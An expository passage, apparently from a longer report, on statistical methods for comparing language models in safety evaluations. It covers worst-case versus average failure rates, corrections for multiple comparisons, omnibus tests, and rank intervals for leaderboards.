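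The average is the better measure when harm adds up over many users, as with mildly offensive responses. Its meaning is clear, evaluators can calculate a confidence interval for it, and it does not depend on how hard they searched for harmful prompts. It also captures a danger that looking only at the worst prompt can miss, since Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful output could become high over many queries even when no single query was likely to produce one.

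Worst-case measures suit harms so serious that one instance would be a disaster, especially when attackers search for weak points. But the highest failure rate an evaluator finds is partly due to luck. If a model fails 5% of the time on every one of 100 prompts and the evaluator samples ten responses to each, there is a 69% chance that at least one prompt will show a failure rate of 30% or more. Re-estimating the failure rates of the worst-looking prompts from fresh responses would correct this.

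Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if it is aimed at the wrong place. Kaur adds that a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack was more likely to succeed on an unsafe model than on a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. About 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure would provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Measuring the campaign's two success rates requires models already known to be safe or unsafe, which few evaluators have.

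A developer who claims that an update is no less safe can test both the average failure rate and the worst case. A non-inferiority test on varied prompts compares the average rates. To compare the worst cases, the developer can attack the old and new versions with the same methods and the same number of attempts, then rerun the most successful attack prompts on both.

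## Comparing many models and many harm categories

A developer who compares two models in 14 categories of harm carries out 14 tests, and a website that ranks ten models implies 45 pairwise comparisons. If the tests are independent and there are no real differences, the chance that *k* of them produce at least one false positive (a p-value below 0.05) is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

This is 51% for 14 tests and 90% for 45.

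The 51% is about right if each category has its own unrelated prompts, because luck in one category does not affect another. The 90% is too high because the pairs share models. A model that happens to do badly will look worse than several others at once, so false positives tend to occur together in the same studies, and more studies have none. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six pairwise tests gave at least one false positive in 19% of simulations, while the formula gives 26%. With ten equally good models, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63%.

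Testing each artifact separately, as Arcuri and Briand recommend, further increases the number of tests. *LLMs in the Heart of Differential Testing* (Isaku, Laaber and colleagues, 2024) used four language models to write software tests for 58 medical rules, with 30 runs per rule. Comparing every pair of models on every rule would take 348 tests. If the models were equally good, about 17 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

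### Three corrections

Suppose tests in five harm categories give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04 and 0.30. Four are below 0.05. The three most common corrections compare them with stricter thresholds:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
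| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by the number of tests still left, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Here it stops at 0.021. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's threshold at 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. Here 0.04 only just qualifies.

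Bonferroni and Holm both limit the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests, to 5%. For Bonferroni with five tests, this chance is at most the sum of the separate chances of a false positive in each test, or 5 × 0.01. For Holm, suppose *m*₀ of the tests involve no real difference. When the rule first declares one of these significant, all *m*₀ of them are still in the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*₀. The chance that any of the *m*₀ p-values is that small is at most *m*₀ × 0.05/*m*₀, or 5%. Neither argument requires the tests to be independent. Holm also keeps every result that Bonferroni keeps, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

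The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. It therefore allows some false positives when there are many real findings. Its guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence.

The choice of correction can determine whether a result counts as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between nine measures of 16 language models. For one of its own measures, three of the six correlations with existing benchmarks were significant without correction. All three remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did after Holm's.

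### The case against correcting

Arcuri and Briand advise against routine Bonferroni corrections. Their point that an engineer has to choose some technique anyway also applies when the threshold is stricter. They also worry that corrections reward researchers for leaving results out. In the example above, the p-value of 0.012 is above the Bonferroni threshold for five tests (0.01) but below the threshold for four (0.0125). A researcher could make that result significant by dropping the category with a p-value of 0.30.

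Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. If a test has 80% power at the 0.05 level, applying Bonferroni for 14 categories lowers its power to about 46%. A developer checking whether a new model is less safe in any category would miss more than half of the declines of the size the test was designed to detect.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that many corrections are meant for claims the researcher isn't making. A researcher who claims a difference in *at least one* of several categories has several chances to be wrong, so that claim needs a correction. But a claim about fraud alone, based on one test of fraud prompts, still has a 5% false-positive rate when there is no difference, however many other categories the researcher tests.

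Rubin is right about the error rate of each test, but that rate doesn't much help readers who see only the significant results. Rubin's argument is strongest when the researcher chose the fraud test in advance or reports all 14 results together.

### Public claims about safety

A public claim needs more protection against false positives than an engineer's private choice, because people who did not see the other comparisons may act on it. A false alarm could lead customers to abandon a safer model, and a false claim of improvement could lead them to rely on a model for requests it handles no better than its predecessor.

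A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison that could have produced the claim. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics package, compares nine models on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. It highlights the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking but applies Holm's correction over all 36 pairs, and three of the eight gaps are then not significant. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) also corrects over every pair, so that the number of tests does not depend on which systems score highest. Preregistering the list of comparisons would let readers check that the correction covers all of them.

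Correcting for multiple comparisons can also favour a developer, because it requires stronger evidence of a decline and so makes "no significant decline in any category" easier to obtain. To support a claim that a new model is no worse in any of 14 categories, the developer should instead run a non-inferiority test in each one.

That claim needs no correction if it requires the model to pass all 14 tests. It can be wrongly accepted only if a category with an unacceptable decline passes its own test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with a 95% interval. However, requiring the model to pass every test reduces power. If the models are equally safe and each independent test has an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, the new model will pass all 14 only 4% of the time. An 80% chance of passing them all requires about 98% power in each category.

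### Testing all the models at once

An omnibus test asks whether there is any difference among several models before asking which ones differ. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which Ugarte and colleagues used to compare judges, ranks all *N* results together. If model *j* has *n*ⱼ results with an average rank of *R̄*ⱼ, the statistic is

*H* = [12/(*N*(*N* + 1))] Σ *n*ⱼ(*R̄*ⱼ − (*N* + 1)/2)².

The term (*N* + 1)/2 is the average of all the ranks, so *H* is large when some models' results tend to rank well above or below that average.

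Suppose three models have three scores each, with no overlap between models. The average ranks are 2, 5 and 8, which gives an *H* of 7.2. Only six of the 1,680 ways to divide the nine ranks among the models separate them completely, so the exact p-value is about 0.004. But a U test on any two of the models gives a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible with three runs each. The omnibus test therefore shows that the models differ, but the follow-up tests cannot show which ones.

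The Kruskal–Wallis test assumes independent samples. When every model answers the same prompts, the Friedman test is the better choice because it ranks the models within each prompt. Repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA) also accounts for the shared prompts, but it compares means. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions, and the ANOVA statistic rose from 2.90 to 4.45 when the analysis accounted for which question each answer belonged to. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

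In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) scored the models in ten harm categories. Their average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. An ANOVA found a significant difference among the models (p = 0.04), but Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing every pair of means, found no significant difference between any two. Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairwise differences to having only ten scores per model.

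The analysis itself seems to be a larger part of the problem. It treated each model's ten scores as a separate sample, although every model faced the same ten categories and average scores ranged from 24% for privacy and impersonation to 96% for misinformation. The published statistics are enough to remove this variation between categories, which raises the ANOVA statistic from 1.68 to about 6.5 and lowers the gap that Tukey's test requires from about 41 points to 21. Each of the six safest models would then differ significantly from each of the three least safe. The order of the six safest, which lie within 3.1 points of one another, would still be unresolved.

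Follow-up tests need correction even after a significant omnibus test. If one of ten models is much worse than the rest, the omnibus test will nearly always be significant. If the other nine are equally safe, uncorrected tests of the 36 pairs among them have a better than even chance of producing at least one false positive. The Holm and Tukey procedures limit the familywise error rate with or without an omnibus test.

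### How many positions are distinguishable

Pairwise tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, can give an interval for each model's rank. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) does this by counting how many models are significantly better or worse than each model. If model A is one of ten, and two of the others are significantly better and five significantly worse, the interval for A's rank runs from third to fifth. The correction can cover only the comparisons involving A or all the comparisons at once. A published table needs a correction that covers them all, because readers will look at every row.

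The interval for a model's rank, like the interval for its score, depends on what counts as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects with 100 versions of the instructions. Almost every model had its own rank when they treated each answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the subjects as the sample, which suits a claim about new subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

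An ordinary bootstrap of the ranks is unreliable when models are tied, because the resampled data preserve any lead a model gained by chance. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks of tied models only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm-corrected tests.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*, using a modified bootstrap that redraws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, 173 entries had attempted 500 programming tasks. The researchers grouped neighbouring entries into a tier if their 80% rank intervals had at least one rank in common. This produced 15 tiers, with 13 entries in the top one. With 95% intervals, the top tier grew to 24 entries. On 12 of the 14 leaderboards, the top tier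 contained at least two models.

These figures are for tests of ability and chat quality, and they probably understate the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks but kept the published responses and judgements fixed, so their intervals leave out variation from generating or judging the responses again.

The top score is also likely to be too high, because a model reaches first place partly through luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than this estimated inflation. The same selection makes the safest-ranked model in a safety comparison look too safe. If ten models all have a true unsafe-response rate of 5% and each receives its own 500 prompts, the lowest observed rate will average about 3.5%.

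Checking a ranking repeatedly as results come in increases the chance of error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and ranked them 200 times as results accumulated. Standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. Their method, which extends the betting approach to every pair of models, was wrong at least once in 1.6% of runs.

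### Rankings from different safety tests

Rank intervals computed from one benchmark do not account for how ranks change with the choice of benchmark or judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places with others, but some in the middle did. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern for 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method, and one model's position varied across nine ranks.

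Tests of AI agents may agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. The paper suggests that the benchmarks measure independent aspects of safety. That is plausible, but some of the rankings used only 50 cases per model, so chance could also have changed the order of models with similar rates.

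### Screening, choosing and publishing

In a first search for weak categories, missing a problem is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* illustrates this with an airport metal detector, where reducing false alarms could let a weapon through. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable default for screening, but for the gravest harms a developer should follow up even a result that is significant only before correction. The follow-up should use new prompts, which also removes the exaggeration caused by selecting the worst results. If the screen flags four of 14 categories, Holm's correction on the new data needs to cover only those four. Partial pooling is an alternative when each category has few prompts.

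Someone choosing a model for their own use can follow Arcuri and Briand and take the one with the best estimated results, without correcting p-values. But if the intervals are wide, the models may differ substantially, and more testing could be worthwhile. If the intervals are narrow and the leading models are close, little is lost by choosing the cheaper one. Either way, the chosen model is likely to do somewhat worse than the score that led to its selection.

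A published ranking should give each model's rate and a rank interval, with the intervals holding for all models at once and based on Holm-corrected paired tests of every pair. Tukey's test is an alternative for comparing means in balanced designs. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest counting one model as better only if its lead exceeds a margin fixed in advance, so that trivial gaps don't separate models. If the ranking is updated while an evaluation is still running, it needs intervals designed for repeated checking, such as those of Khosravi and Huo.
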